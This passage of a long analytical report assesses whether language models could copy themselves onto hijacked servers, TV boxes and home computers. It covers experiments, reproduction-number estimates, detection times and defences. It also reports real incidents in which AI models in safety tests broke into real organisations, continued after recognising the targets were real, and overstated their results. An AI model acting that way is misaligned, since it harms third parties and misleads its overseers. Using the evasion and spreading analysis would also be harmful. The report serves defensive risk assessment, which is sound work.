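The shortage multiplies the other difficulties. To illustrate with made-up shares, suppose that one in 100 reachable servers has a suitable graphics processor, and that one in 100 of those has a flaw the model can exploit. Only one server in 10,000 would then be usable. If the model got a working copy running on 13% of those, roughly the rate that the Fudan and Palisade tests suggest, it would gain one copy for about every 77,000 servers it examined.

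Counts of AI servers that are open to the internet overstate the supply of hijackable hardware. Someone who can send questions to a model on such a server can't necessarily install anything there. The server's graphics memory may also be full already, since people who pay for graphics processors usually have a use for them. In the tests so far, the processors were free for the agent to use.

However, a worm may not need many of these servers if its copies share models, as in the Toronto experiment, where about two processors served 20 copies. At that ratio, 1,000 hijacked processors could serve 10,000 copies. The shortage of graphics processors therefore limits such a worm much less than one that installs a model on every computer it infects.

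### Home computers

A year ago, malware that used a model on the victim's own computer was still a curiosity. The newsletter Import AI (2025) described a prototype that worked on a gaming desktop after some help from its creator. The creator thought the technique was limited to high-end workstations and new PCs with built-in AI hardware, because most computers had neither a model nor a chip powerful enough to run one.

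Smaller models have since widened the choice. According to the newsletter *Newsroom Test*, Google's Gemma 4 12B runs on any laptop with 16 GB of memory, without a graphics processor, and is as capable as the 26B version. The rule of thumb for memory gives a rough upper limit for each kind of hardware:

| Hardware | Memory | Largest model at 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap TV box | 4 GB | 7B |
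| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | 27B |
| Good gaming card | 24 GB | 40B |
| Data-centre processor | 80 GB | 133B |

These limits are too generous for a hijacked machine because they leave no room for the operating system or the owner's programs, and little for the text the model is working on. A 27B model with 32,000 tokens of text needs 27.4 GB, which is too much for the gaming card as well as the laptop.

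Home computers have other drawbacks for an intruder. People turn them off, close their lids and notice when they become slow or hot. A TV box often stays plugged in all day, and its owner rarely checks what it is doing. It is also more likely to be insecure, as Kimwolf showed.

### What fits on one cheap device

In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, AI security writer Adrian Saxton (2026) tested a very small model, a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, on a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. The model file was 768 MB. The board processed about 37 tokens of input a second and generated about 13, while continuing to do its normal job.

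The model was quick but unreliable, passing six of eight checks. Saxton told it to control three devices and refuse requests for any others, but when asked to switch on a garage light that was not on the list, it produced the command anyway. This was a tiny test of one model, but the task was much easier than breaking into a computer, which requires an agent to make many correct decisions in a row.

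Saxton had also prepared the four-billion-parameter version, but it never ran because it needed about 3.6 GB of memory and the board had only 3 GB free. The board nominally had enough memory for a larger model, but its ordinary work used some of that memory. A hijacked device would have the same problem unless the intruder stopped its normal functions, which the owner would probably notice.

A single cheap device can run only a very small model at a useful speed, and models that small are not nearly capable enough to run a worm.

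### One model on fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman carried out three experiments that news reports have often run together. None of them shows the whole process.

| | Television boxes | Unfamiliar hardware | Emulated devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can cheap devices run a model together? | Can a small model install another on hardware it doesn't know? | Can a model spread through a network? |
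| Model installed | Gemma4-26B-A4B | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
| Who installed it | the researchers | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.2 |
| Result | 0.39 tokens a second | worked on 8 of 9 hardware types | all 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials |

For the first experiment, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in all. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that each box had 4 GB of memory. Gemma4-26B-A4B needs 14.4 GB when quantized to 4 bits, so it could not fit on a single box.

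A language model consists of layers, each of which does some arithmetic and passes its result to the next, so different layers can run on different machines. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news account of the study, each box held two layers. The first box sent its result over the local network to the second, and so on until the fifteenth box had finished and the model had produced one token. The process then repeated for the next token. At 4 bits, each box's share of the model would be just under 1 GB.

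At 0.39 tokens a second, each token took about 2.6 seconds, or 0.17 seconds per box. Splitting the model solved the memory problem but did not speed up the work, because each box had to wait for the one before it.

The experiment involved no hacking or copying. The researchers owned the boxes and divided up the model themselves. Some reports got this wrong. In *Самореплицирующийся ИИ-червь от Anthropic заразил и использовал умные устройства*, a report on a Russian science site, Гоменюк (2026) attributes the 0.39 tokens a second to GLM-5.2 and says the model replicated across the boxes. GLM-5.2, which is nearly 30 times as large as the Gemma model, never ran on them.

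AINews' *GLM-5.2* reports that GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, ten times as many as the Gemma model. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would need about 450 GB, or around 470 boxes if each again held just under 1 GB. Each token would also take ten times as much arithmetic, so on the same kind of processor the model would generate about 0.04 tokens a second and take three days to generate 10,000. This estimate is crude, but it shows how much the Russian report's mistake changes the meaning of the result.

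The 15 boxes also shared a local network. Few homes contain even two or three such boxes, so a hijacked group would have to pass intermediate results over the internet. If each of the 15 handovers took an extra 50 milliseconds, the speed would drop to 0.3 tokens a second, or one token every 3.3 seconds. The delay would be longer if some boxes were far apart or had poor connections.

A group is also less dependable than any one of its members. If one box goes offline, two of the model's layers disappear and the other 14 boxes can't produce anything until a replacement takes over. If each box were available 95% of the time, independently of the rest, all 15 would be available at once only 46% of the time. Spare boxes could cover for missing ones, but each spare reduces the number of models that a given set of devices can run. As 华尔街见闻 says, unplugging one box would make no difference to a huge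 network of them, but it would interrupt the group that box belongs to.

### What can a model do at that speed?

The 15 boxes would take 7.1 hours to generate 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words. Saxton's board, running a much weaker model, would take 13 minutes. In a full day, the boxes could generate about 34,000 tokens.

At the television boxes' speed, a model would need many hours to attempt a task like the Fudan group's hacking test, which gave models around 40 minutes or 40 steps per try. In 40 minutes, a model on the boxes would write 936 tokens. Spread over 40 steps, that is 23 tokens, or fewer than 20 words, for each step's reasoning and command.

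The Toronto worm needed even more, since it queried its model hundreds of times for each machine. If it had made 300 queries and received 100 tokens each time, the television boxes would have taken 21 hours to produce the answers for one machine. Running nonstop for a week, one group of boxes could produce the answers for about eight of the test network's 33 machines.

An agent also has to read error messages, lists of files and its own earlier notes. Saxton's board read about three times as fast as it wrote. In long jobs, agents commonly read much more than three times as much as they write, so an agent on a device like that could spend most of its time reading. Its writing speed alone would then overstate how fast it works. It is unclear how far this applies to the television boxes, because splitting a model changes both speeds.

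A slow model could still replicate. Many household devices go without updates for years, so a flaw that a model finds will probably still be there a day later. The copies could also work at the same time, and each would need to succeed only occasionally. Zhou and Freeman expect such a program to spread slowly. But a slow model is at a serious disadvantage against a well-maintained machine. Its attack might last all day, which would give the owner or an automatic defence more time to react, and the machine might receive an update before the model had finished.

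### Scaling up to two million devices

华尔街见闻 also reports a calculation from the study based on Kimwolf's size. If a similar worm took over two million devices and organised them into groups of 15, it could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once. Together, the copies would produce 80,000 tokens a second, as much as 40 H100 data-centre processors.

The number of copies comes from simple division, but the total speed of 80,000 tokens a second doesn't follow from the experiment. The researchers measured 0.39 tokens a second per copy, so 133,000 copies would produce about 52,000. Reaching 80,000 would require 0.6 per copy, about 50% more than they measured. 华尔街见闻 does not explain the difference.

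There are at least two possible reasons. The calculation may assume faster devices than the 15 in the experiment, or it may assume that each group handles more than one request at a time. When a single request passes through 15 devices in turn, 14 of them are idle at any moment, so a group might produce more tokens in total by working on several requests at once, though no single answer would arrive sooner. At the measured speed, the same comparison would make the two million devices equal to 26 H100s instead of 40.

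Even 26 H100s may be too high an estimate, since it assumes every hijacked device is a TV box with enough spare memory. Only about two-thirds of Kimwolf's devices were TV boxes. Those would form 89,000 groups, which at the measured speed would produce about 35,000 tokens a second, or as much as 17 H100s. Slower connections and missing group members would reduce the total further.

The comparison with data-centre processors can also mislead. Forty H100s in one building could run a much larger model than Gemma4-26B-A4B and give one difficult problem a great deal of computing power, while the television boxes could only run many copies of the same small model. The boxes would suit a job that divides into thousands of separate parts. But in a job where each step depends on the last, such as working through one company's network, an attacker would still get only 0.39 or 0.6 tokens a second.

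Forty processors' worth of computing power is also not much for a criminal who can hijack two million devices. Renting 40 A100s would cost $960 to $1,920 a day, based on Palisade's figure of $1 to $2 an hour for each. H100s are newer and cost more, but a successful criminal group could still afford them. As with the Toronto worm, the main advantage of hijacked devices over rented processors is that no rental company can cut the program off, which matters most if the program has to survive without an owner.

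### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

Besides enough memory, a computer needs model-running software that suits its processor, operating system and other installed programs. People who set up models at home often spend hours getting this right, and it was also a common point of failure in the Palisade and Toronto experiments. A program that could handle only one kind of machine would have far less hardware available to it.

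In the second Anthropic experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to install Llama3.1-8B on nine types of hardware. According to 华尔街见闻, the hardware included a small developer board, a Mac and a computer with an RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card. Qwen read the error messages, installed missing software and got Llama running on eight of the nine.

This is an impressive range for a 9B model. The author of conventional malware has to prepare it for each type of machine, so Zhou and Freeman regard the ability to work out unfamiliar devices as an advantage. But the hardware that 华尔街见闻 names is mostly better than the neglected devices typically found in botnets. By the rule of thumb, Llama3.1-8B needs 4.8 GB of memory at 4 bits and Qwen3.5-9B needs 5.4 GB. A $55 television box has 4 GB in total, so it could hold neither model.

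Eight out of nine is the share of hardware types on which a model ran, not the share of attempts that succeeded. In a related test of Qwen3.5-9B, the first generation of agents completed the installation 45% of the time. When an agent got stuck, the harness started a new one and gave it the earlier agents' notes, including the errors they had met and the approaches they had tried. Over six generations, the success rate rose to between 61% and 84% without any change to the model's weights.

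A worm that achieved the same improvement could use almost twice as many of the machines it broke into. The notes would be easy to move because they are tiny compared with the weights. But the result covers only installation, and the harness supplied the successors. Copies on hijacked machines would have to pass the notes on themselves. The notes would probably help most with types of hardware that earlier copies had already met.

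The researchers also let Qwen3.5-9B ask Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, for advice, but this helped less than notes did. 华尔街见闻 reports that it made no difference, because the small model didn't know what to ask when a complicated fault stopped it. A weak model on a cheap device may therefore not become capable just because it can contact a strong one. In the Toronto design, by contrast, the strong model made all the decisions and the weak machines only carried them out.

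### Eight emulated devices

The third experiment tested whether a worm could spread among eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and were closed off from the internet. The worm started on one machine and had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four trials and seven in the fifth. If those counts include the starting device, it spread to 34 of a possible 35 devices across the five trials.

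None of the other open models completed the whole process.

The success rate was high partly because the test devices accepted commands without a login, so the model never had to break in. Zhou and Freeman say the result is therefore an upper bound for real devices.

Second, The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the emulated devices it took over were too small for it. It installed Llama3.1-8B on them instead. Like the closed models in the Palisade experiment, GLM-5.2 therefore copied a different model rather than itself.

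Each device ended up with a working model that probably could not continue the process. Other small models had failed the same test, and Llama3.1-8B is smaller and older than most of those in current use. Switching off the separate server would have stopped the spread. A worm designed this way needs at least one machine powerful enough to run GLM-5.2, so the shortage of graphics processors would still limit it.

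Many of the television boxes in Kimwolf had no built-in security, so a test without a login may be fairly realistic about the last step of breaking into such devices. It leaves out the problem of reaching devices inside people's homes, which Kimwolf's operators had to solve first. The Anthropic result is almost no evidence of how often a model would get into better-protected devices.

### Is the threat new?

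Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and chief executive of the software company CIQ, argued that the experiments didn't show self-replication, hacking or agency. Nolan quotes him as complaining that the study "was engineered to succeed", since the researchers' own software started the agents, told them to spread and left the targets open. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw the study as a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

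Kurtzer is right that the third experiment did not involve hacking, and right about self-replication if the term means that a model copies its own weights. The objection about agency is weaker, because Zhou and Freeman did not claim that models want to spread, and a criminal could give a worm the same instruction that the researchers did. The study also admits the main gap in a statement that Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

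Another criticism is that the danger already exists without AI. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. The history of the Mirai and Kimwolf botnets supports this. Somebody could attach a model file to a conventional botnet and call the result self-replicating AI, even though the model would do nothing to help it spread.

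On identical television boxes with no security, a language model would probably be a handicap, because a conventional program is far smaller and faster and doesn't make a model's occasional mistakes. A model would have an advantage only where a fixed program fails, such as on a device the programmer never prepared for or after a defence has changed. The test on nine types of hardware is therefore better evidence of a new danger than the spread across eight identical emulated devices, although the test attracted less attention.

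Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. That would remove the need for the separate server, but a 30B model would still take up 18 GB at 4 bits, which would fit on a good gaming card with some room for text. It would have to run in pieces on television boxes, at about the speed of the Gemma model or slower.

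## Could a population of copies outlast the defenders?

A self-copying model would constantly lose copies, whatever hardware it ran on. Owners unplug machines and throw away television boxes, and administrators reinstall operating systems. The population would last only if the surviving copies replaced the lost ones.

### When a population grows

A population of copies grows if its reproduction number, *R*, is above one:

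R = attempts before removal × chance that an attempt produces a working copy

A population with an R below one dies out, but slowly if R is close to one. Starting from 1,000 copies, it takes ten generations to disappear at an R of 0.5. At an R of 0.8, it takes 31 generations and produces about 4,000 new copies before disappearing.

Luck matters when there are few copies. If copying and removal both happen at steady rates, a population that starts from a single copy dies out with probability 1/R. Even with an R of 2, half of these populations would die out.

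R also falls as a population grows, because the easy targets run out. Suppose R starts at 3. Once two-thirds of the vulnerable machines have been infected or fixed, only a third of the original targets remain, so R drops to 1 and growth stops. In general, growth stops once a share 1 − 1/R of the vulnerable machines has been infected or fixed, where R is the starting value. It may stop sooner in practice, because the weakest machines tend to be infected first and the remaining ones are harder to infect. In the Toronto experiment, the worm slowed down in this way within a week.

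The outcome then depends on whether owners fix the flaw or only delete the copy. If they fix the flaw, the worm can't reinfect their machines, and the outbreak eventually dies out. If they only delete the copy, the worm can infect the same machines again. In the simplest model of such an infection, the population settles at a constant level, with a share 1 − 1/R of the vulnerable machines infected at any time. At an R of 1.5, that is a third of them. Copies could persist for years this way without their total number growing, much as older malware has survived on neglected computers.

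### A worked example

Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 33% of its laboratory runs, and Air and colleagues put the time for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes. The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, and assumes every attempt takes 50 minutes, whether or not it succeeds. If all targets were as easy as the laboratory's, a copy would need about three attempts, or two and a half hours, to produce another. If only one target in a thousand were that easy and the rest were impossible, it would need about 3,000 attempts, or 104 days.

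Whether 104 days is too long depends on how soon somebody notices the copy. The best-known figures on detection times come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. The ten-day figure that Palisade cites comes from the 2024 edition. The table assumes that defenders remove a copy as soon as they detect it.

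| Time until removal | Attempts | R if every target is easy | R if one in a thousand is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 288 | 96 | 0.10 |
| 14 days | 403 | 134 | 0.13 |
| 122 days | 3,514 | 1,170 | 1.2 |

If targets were like those in the laboratory, no realistic detection time would stop the spread. If only one target in a thousand is easy, a population that defenders detect after 14 days dies out quickly, but one that stays hidden as long as a typical espionage intrusion grows slightly. With detection at 14 days, the population holds steady if one target in 134 is easy. The share of easy targets matters far more than whether detection takes 10 or 14 days, and none of the experiments measured that share.

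The example may underestimate how fast the worm spreads, because a program would probably not spend 50 minutes on every machine it can't break into. If it gave up on those machines after five minutes, it would replace itself in 10.5 days instead of 104, and its R at 14 days would be 1.3. The example may also overestimate the spread, because a copy that attacks a new machine every 50 minutes for two weeks makes about 400 attempts, and the defenders of a real network might react to the first few.

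Detection times also vary a lot between machines. R depends on the average lifetime of a copy, which a few neglected machines can raise well above the median. Suppose that 70% of copies last 14 days and the other 30% run unnoticed for a year. With one easy target in a thousand, R would then be 1.1 instead of 0.13, and nearly all the new copies would come from the neglected machines.

### What the detection figures cover

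Mandiant's median is a rough guide to how long a copy of a model would last. It includes only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, at organisations that called in investigators. It also measures only the time until detection, and removal can take longer. A copy might last longer on a household device such as a television box, which has no security staff and whose owner may never learn that anything is wrong.

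According to Mandiant, the recent increase came largely from intruders who hid in edge devices. These are machines, such as routers, at the boundary of a company's network, and they usually lack monitoring software. Kutscher reports that intruders using BRICKSTORM, malware found on such devices, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found the intruder, they could no longer see how the break-in happened.

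Intruders last longest on edge devices, but most of these have too little storage for a language model. A model needs a machine with plenty of memory and keeps the processor busy, so it is easier to notice than a spy who waits quietly for passwords. Defenders would probably find it sooner than the 122-day median.

Zhou and Freeman expect a population on cheap household devices to grow slowly, "with a doubling time of days", which Nolan reports as a doubling every few days. If that means three days, one infected device would become about 25 in two weeks and two million, the size of the Kimwolf botnet, in nine weeks. By comparison, the Mirai botnet at first doubled every 75 minutes.

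Such slow growth gives defenders a chance. If the estimate excludes removals, a doubling time of three days means that each copy produces a successor about every 4.3 days. The population would shrink if defenders removed copies, on average, sooner than 4.3 days after they appeared. A company might manage this on its own machines, but people rarely check their television boxes that often. For those devices, the nine weeks would mainly help those who can act on many at once, such as manufacturers and internet providers, provided that somebody noticed the worm before it had spread far.

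### Is there an off switch?

Air and colleagues write that "there is no single off switch" once a model is replicating outside the machines it started on. They conclude that defenders would have to disable every copy.

Defenders can win without disabling every copy. If they remove copies faster than new ones appear, the rest will die out, although the last of them may take years. No company could cut off a copy that has its own weights, but earlier self-copying programs had no off switch either, apart from accidents such as WannaCry's. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly made a similar point about the Palisade study, and Futurism quotes him as saying that malware "has been moving copies of itself around for decades".

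*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* makes the stronger claim that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the Toronto group's worm, because the surviving copies would share out the work and could reinfect cleaned machines. This goes too far for that design, since disabling the few machines with models would leave all the other copies unable to devise an attack.

The Toronto copies also cooperated. They reserved targets through a shared service, so that no two attacked the same machine, and put stolen passwords in a shared store. Cooperation makes a worm more efficient, but defenders can block anything that all the copies use, or turn it against them, as CrowdStrike did in August 2026 with the channel that Sality's machines communicated through. Copies that share nothing don't have this weakness, but they waste effort attacking the same targets and repeat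 one another's mistakes.

#### Would anyone notice in time?

According to Air and colleagues, the copies would be hard to detect for several reasons. Their agents varied how they moved the weights from run to run and how they set up each copy, so defenders could not search for one fixed pattern. Large models are also common on AI servers, and a new copy could appear before a security team had dealt with the last one.

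The argument about speed is sound but not specific to AI. Criminal groups often divide the work, with one gang breaking in and then selling or passing the access to another. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A company that waits for an employee to read an alert is therefore already too slow for some human attackers. The speed of copying matters only when the next easy target is quick to find. In the example with one easy target in a thousand, the 50 minutes spent copying the model are a tiny part of the 104 days.

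However, Air and colleagues list signs that could reveal a replicating model: very large transfers, unusual use of graphics processors, new programs for running models, and network scanning. The transfers become easier to notice as the worm spreads faster. The weights of a 27B model take up 54 GB at 16 bits, so a copy that replaced itself every two and a half hours would send out about 520 GB a day. A population that spread slowly would produce much less traffic per day, but defenders would have more time to find it.

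O'Reilly expected monitoring to make a large difference, while Palisade's Jeffrey Ladish feared that nobody could shut a rogue AI down. Both may be right, but about different machines. A well-run company would probably notice an unauthorized language model on its servers. The owner of a forgotten server might not notice until the electricity bill arrived, and a household might never notice that its television box had slowed down. Nobody has measured how long a copy lasts on either well-monitored or neglected machines.

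### Errors that build up

Mistakes in choosing settings, installing supporting software and passing on instructions can accumulate from one copy to the next, even though the model's weights stay the same.

The falling success rate over three hops in the Palisade experiments (19%, 9%, then 6%) isn't clear evidence of such decay, because the targets differed and the drop from 9% to 6% could easily be chance. But even a moderate decline would matter a great deal if it continued. Suppose that R starts at 3 and falls by 30% with each generation, roughly the drop between the second and third hops, to 2.1, 1.5, 1.0 and then 0.7. The population would reach nine or ten times its original size and then shrink, even if defenders did nothing.

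The population might not decline this way, for two reasons. First, badly installed copies produce few successors, so most new copies would descend from well-installed ones. As in natural selection, this would slow the decline to the extent that copies pass on their own set-up. Second, agents can learn from earlier attempts, as they did from their predecessors' notes in Anthropic's installation test. A population that passed on good notes could improve with each generation, although wrong notes would spread just as easily.

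The Toronto worm produced the longest lines of copies so far, up to seven generations, without visibly deteriorating. But all its copies sent their queries to the same professionally installed models, so installation faults could not build up. The agent also sometimes changed its own code. Over many generations this could become a problem, since a change that helps on one machine may cause failures on the next, and every later copy in that line would inherit it.

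### Defences

R is a product, so the effects of different defences multiply. If R starts at 3, fixing half of the vulnerable machines lowers it to 1.5, and also removing copies in half the time lowers it to 0.75. Neither measure has to be perfect, though it takes both to bring R below 1. This is the main reason for optimism about defending against such a worm with ordinary methods, which make up most of the proposals.

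**Separating networks.** The Toronto group recommends wider use of network isolation and of "zero trust", in which a machine has to prove that it is allowed to make each connection, even inside its own company's network. Isolation limits how many machines a copy can try. Each machine on the test network could reach 32 others. If the researchers had divided the network into three closed sections of 11 machines, each copy could have tried only ten. Isolation might also cut copies on weak machines off from the models they depend on. The group did not run its worm on a divided network, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In practice, sections are rarely closed, because people need to work across them.

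Patches reduced Conficker and WannaCry infections, but **faster patching** would not stop every attack. Kutscher estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch appears. Software flaws also accounted for only 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated, and patches don't fix weak passwords. Faster patching may work better against a small model than against attackers in general. The Toronto worm needed published instructions to use the newest flaws, so it could not have been among the first attackers.

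**AI-assisted repair.** The Toronto group also suggests turning its program into a tool that finds and fixes weaknesses before a worm arrives. Its results make the finding part plausible. The worm gained full control of only 70% of the machines but correctly identified the weakness on 95%, so an owner with its findings could have fixed nearly all of them. But the researchers had planted those weaknesses, and on ordinary machines such a tool might miss more of them or raise false alarms. Fixing weaknesses is also harder to automate than finding them, because a fix can break software that people rely on.

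**Earlier detection.** Kutscher advises companies to treat minor malware alerts as signs of a serious attack, to watch for abnormal behaviour instead of relying on lists of known malicious files, and to keep logs for well over 90 days. Watching behaviour suits this threat because every copy of a model, however it is set up, has to move and run something very large. Some evidence suggests companies are getting better at noticing intruders, as they found the first signs themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. But the median time to detection also rose in 2025, so better monitoring has not yet outpaced the attackers.

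**Action by providers.** Internet and hosting companies can act on thousands of machines without waiting for each owner. The best evidence comes from Mirai, which almost vanished from Telefónica Colombia's network within months, apparently because the company stepped in. Hosting companies might have even more influence over a worm that needs data-centre processors, because they own the buildings that house many of them. In Palisade's chain across four countries, only three companies supplied the four machines. Getting court orders in four countries would be slow, but a hosting company can disconnect a customer's machine under its own terms of service. It would first have to identify the hijacked machines, and a hijacked model server looks much like one that the customer runs on purpose.

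**Rules for device makers.** Since April 2024, British law has banned shared default passwords on new consumer devices and required manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. Under the version adopted in 2024, most of its requirements apply from December 2027. A ban on default passwords would have stopped the original Mirai, which had no other way to break into devices. It would do less against Kimwolf, which infected unofficial television boxes from obscure brands, some of them sold with malware already installed. Sellers of such boxes may ignore the rules, and the boxes people already own will stay insecure for as long as they are in use.

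## Has it happened outside the laboratory, and would a model start by itself?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a language model running on hijacked computers and spreading between them. After the Palisade experiment in May, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly told The Guardian that he knew of no such case outside the laboratory, according to Futurism. In October, Kovacs (2026) wrote in *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* that small models may soon be able to spread by themselves, and Bonifacic also treated self-replication as a future danger.

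A large outbreak would be hard to miss, because security companies watch the internet for infected machines scanning for new victims. Researchers used this kind of monitoring to reconstruct the growth of the Mirai botnet. A few copies on neglected servers could escape notice, however. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore good evidence that no model has spread widely, but weak evidence that nobody has tried.

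### Malware that asks a model for instructions

In November 2025, Google's threat-intelligence group reported the first malware it had seen use a language model during a real operation. Russian state hackers had used the program, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, against targets in Ukraine. It used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write commands for collecting documents and information about the infected computer. The model is small and open, but the malware accessed it over the internet on Hugging Face's servers. The hackers chose the victims and delivered the malware themselves, so the model met none of the five requirements for keeping itself running on hijacked computers.

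Google also described PROMPTFLUX, an unfinished program that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code. It tried to copy itself to USB drives and shared folders, but Google judged that it could not yet break into anything. In February 2026, Google reported on HONESTCUE, which requested part of its code from Gemini while running. All three programs depended on a company that could close the accounts they used.

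The PromptLock ransomware used a small open model, GPT-OSS-20b, instead of a commercial service. Researchers at New York University said it was their own prototype after the security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. It had no known victims.

### Intrusions that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The company estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The campaign clearly met the requirement of gaining access. Claude also searched the victims' networks for weaknesses, though people had chosen the organisations.

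Claude ran on Anthropic's servers throughout the campaign, and the company cut off access by banning the accounts. Like the agents in laboratory tests, Claude sometimes overstated its results, for example by reporting login details that did not work.

### Stolen AI services and hijacked AI servers

Some thieves steal access to a model. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described criminals who ran language models through stolen cloud accounts, which it estimated could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* describes a more prominent case from April 2026. According to Bloomberg, a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to only 40 large technology companies. In both cases, the intruders could send the model questions, but the provider still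 controlled the computers it ran on and could cut off their access.

Other thieves hijack servers for their processors. In November 2025 the security company Oligo described ShadowRay 2.0, a campaign that took over groups of servers used for AI work and mined cryptocurrency on them. The malware spread between groups by itself, and Oligo thought that a language model had written some of its code. Although no model ran on the hijacked servers, the campaign shows that ordinary malware can find and hijack the scarce kind of machine that could run a capable model.

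### Break-ins during safety tests

In 2026, models attacked real computers that nobody had meant them to attack. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's internal systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

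All three models were doing capture-the-flag exercises. The testers had told them that everything around them was simulated and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
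- Code that Claude Mythos 5 had released ran on 15 outside systems before an automatic security check withdrew it about an hour later. Mythos 5 also got into the systems of a security company that it had not set out to attack.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

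The research model's run is the best real-world evidence on the first requirement, finding a suitable machine. The model found a vulnerable machine among thousands, whereas the researchers in the Palisade and Fudan experiments told the model which machine to attack. However, one break-in after 9,000 scans shouldn't be treated as a success rate, because the model stopped after that break-in and may have examined most of the targets only briefly. It also wasn't looking for a machine with enough memory to run a language model.

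None of the three models tried to copy itself elsewhere, according to Anthropic. This is weak evidence about open models, which can download their own weights.

Anthropic also reports that the break-ins relied on basic techniques rather than complex flaws. Much smaller models have exploited simple weaknesses in laboratory tests, so these break-ins may not have required Claude's full ability. But the runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of work, and staying on course for that long probably did require it, since open models do worst on long attacks.

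The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

The table lists these incidents alongside the earlier ones. No model set up a copy of itself in any of them, so none of them met the last three requirements: getting a model running, copying repeatedly and surviving removal.

| Event | Where the model ran | Who started it | What the model did towards the requirements |
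|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL, 2025 | Hugging Face's servers | Russian state hackers | nothing |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's servers | Chinese state hackers | gained access |
| ShadowRay 2.0, 2025 | no model on the hijacked servers | criminals | nothing; ordinary malware did the spreading |
| OpenAI tests, 2026 | the developer's servers | testers | gained access |
| Anthropic tests, 2026 | the developer's servers | testers | gained access; in one case also found the machine |

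### Had the models gone rogue?

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) called OpenAI's models "rogue". Anthropic at first described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, because Claude had said it was in a simulation.

Anthropic changed its mind within six weeks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, and concludes that the models had behaved badly by interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and by persisting with the task even when this could cause harm.

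To test Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation, the researchers restarted its run at various points and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to judge that the internet was real. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

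Even so, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to hide evidence. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. These models recklessly pursued a goal people had given them, which is different from trying to survive.

Such behaviour can be common when a model has the opportunity. The three incidents that Anthropic first reported involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but most of those runs may never have had a working internet connection. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its test of Mythos 5. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*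 (2026). The rate of one in 23,500 is therefore a poor guide to how an agent with open internet access would behave.

Milder cases also occurred in Anthropic's ordinary internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server and getting around restrictions on data, with minimal effect on the outside world.

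### Do models copy themselves without being told to?

The most-cited evidence comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the agents tested showed a strong tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The experiment measured something more ordinary than attempts at escape or self-preservation, though the result is often taken as evidence of them.

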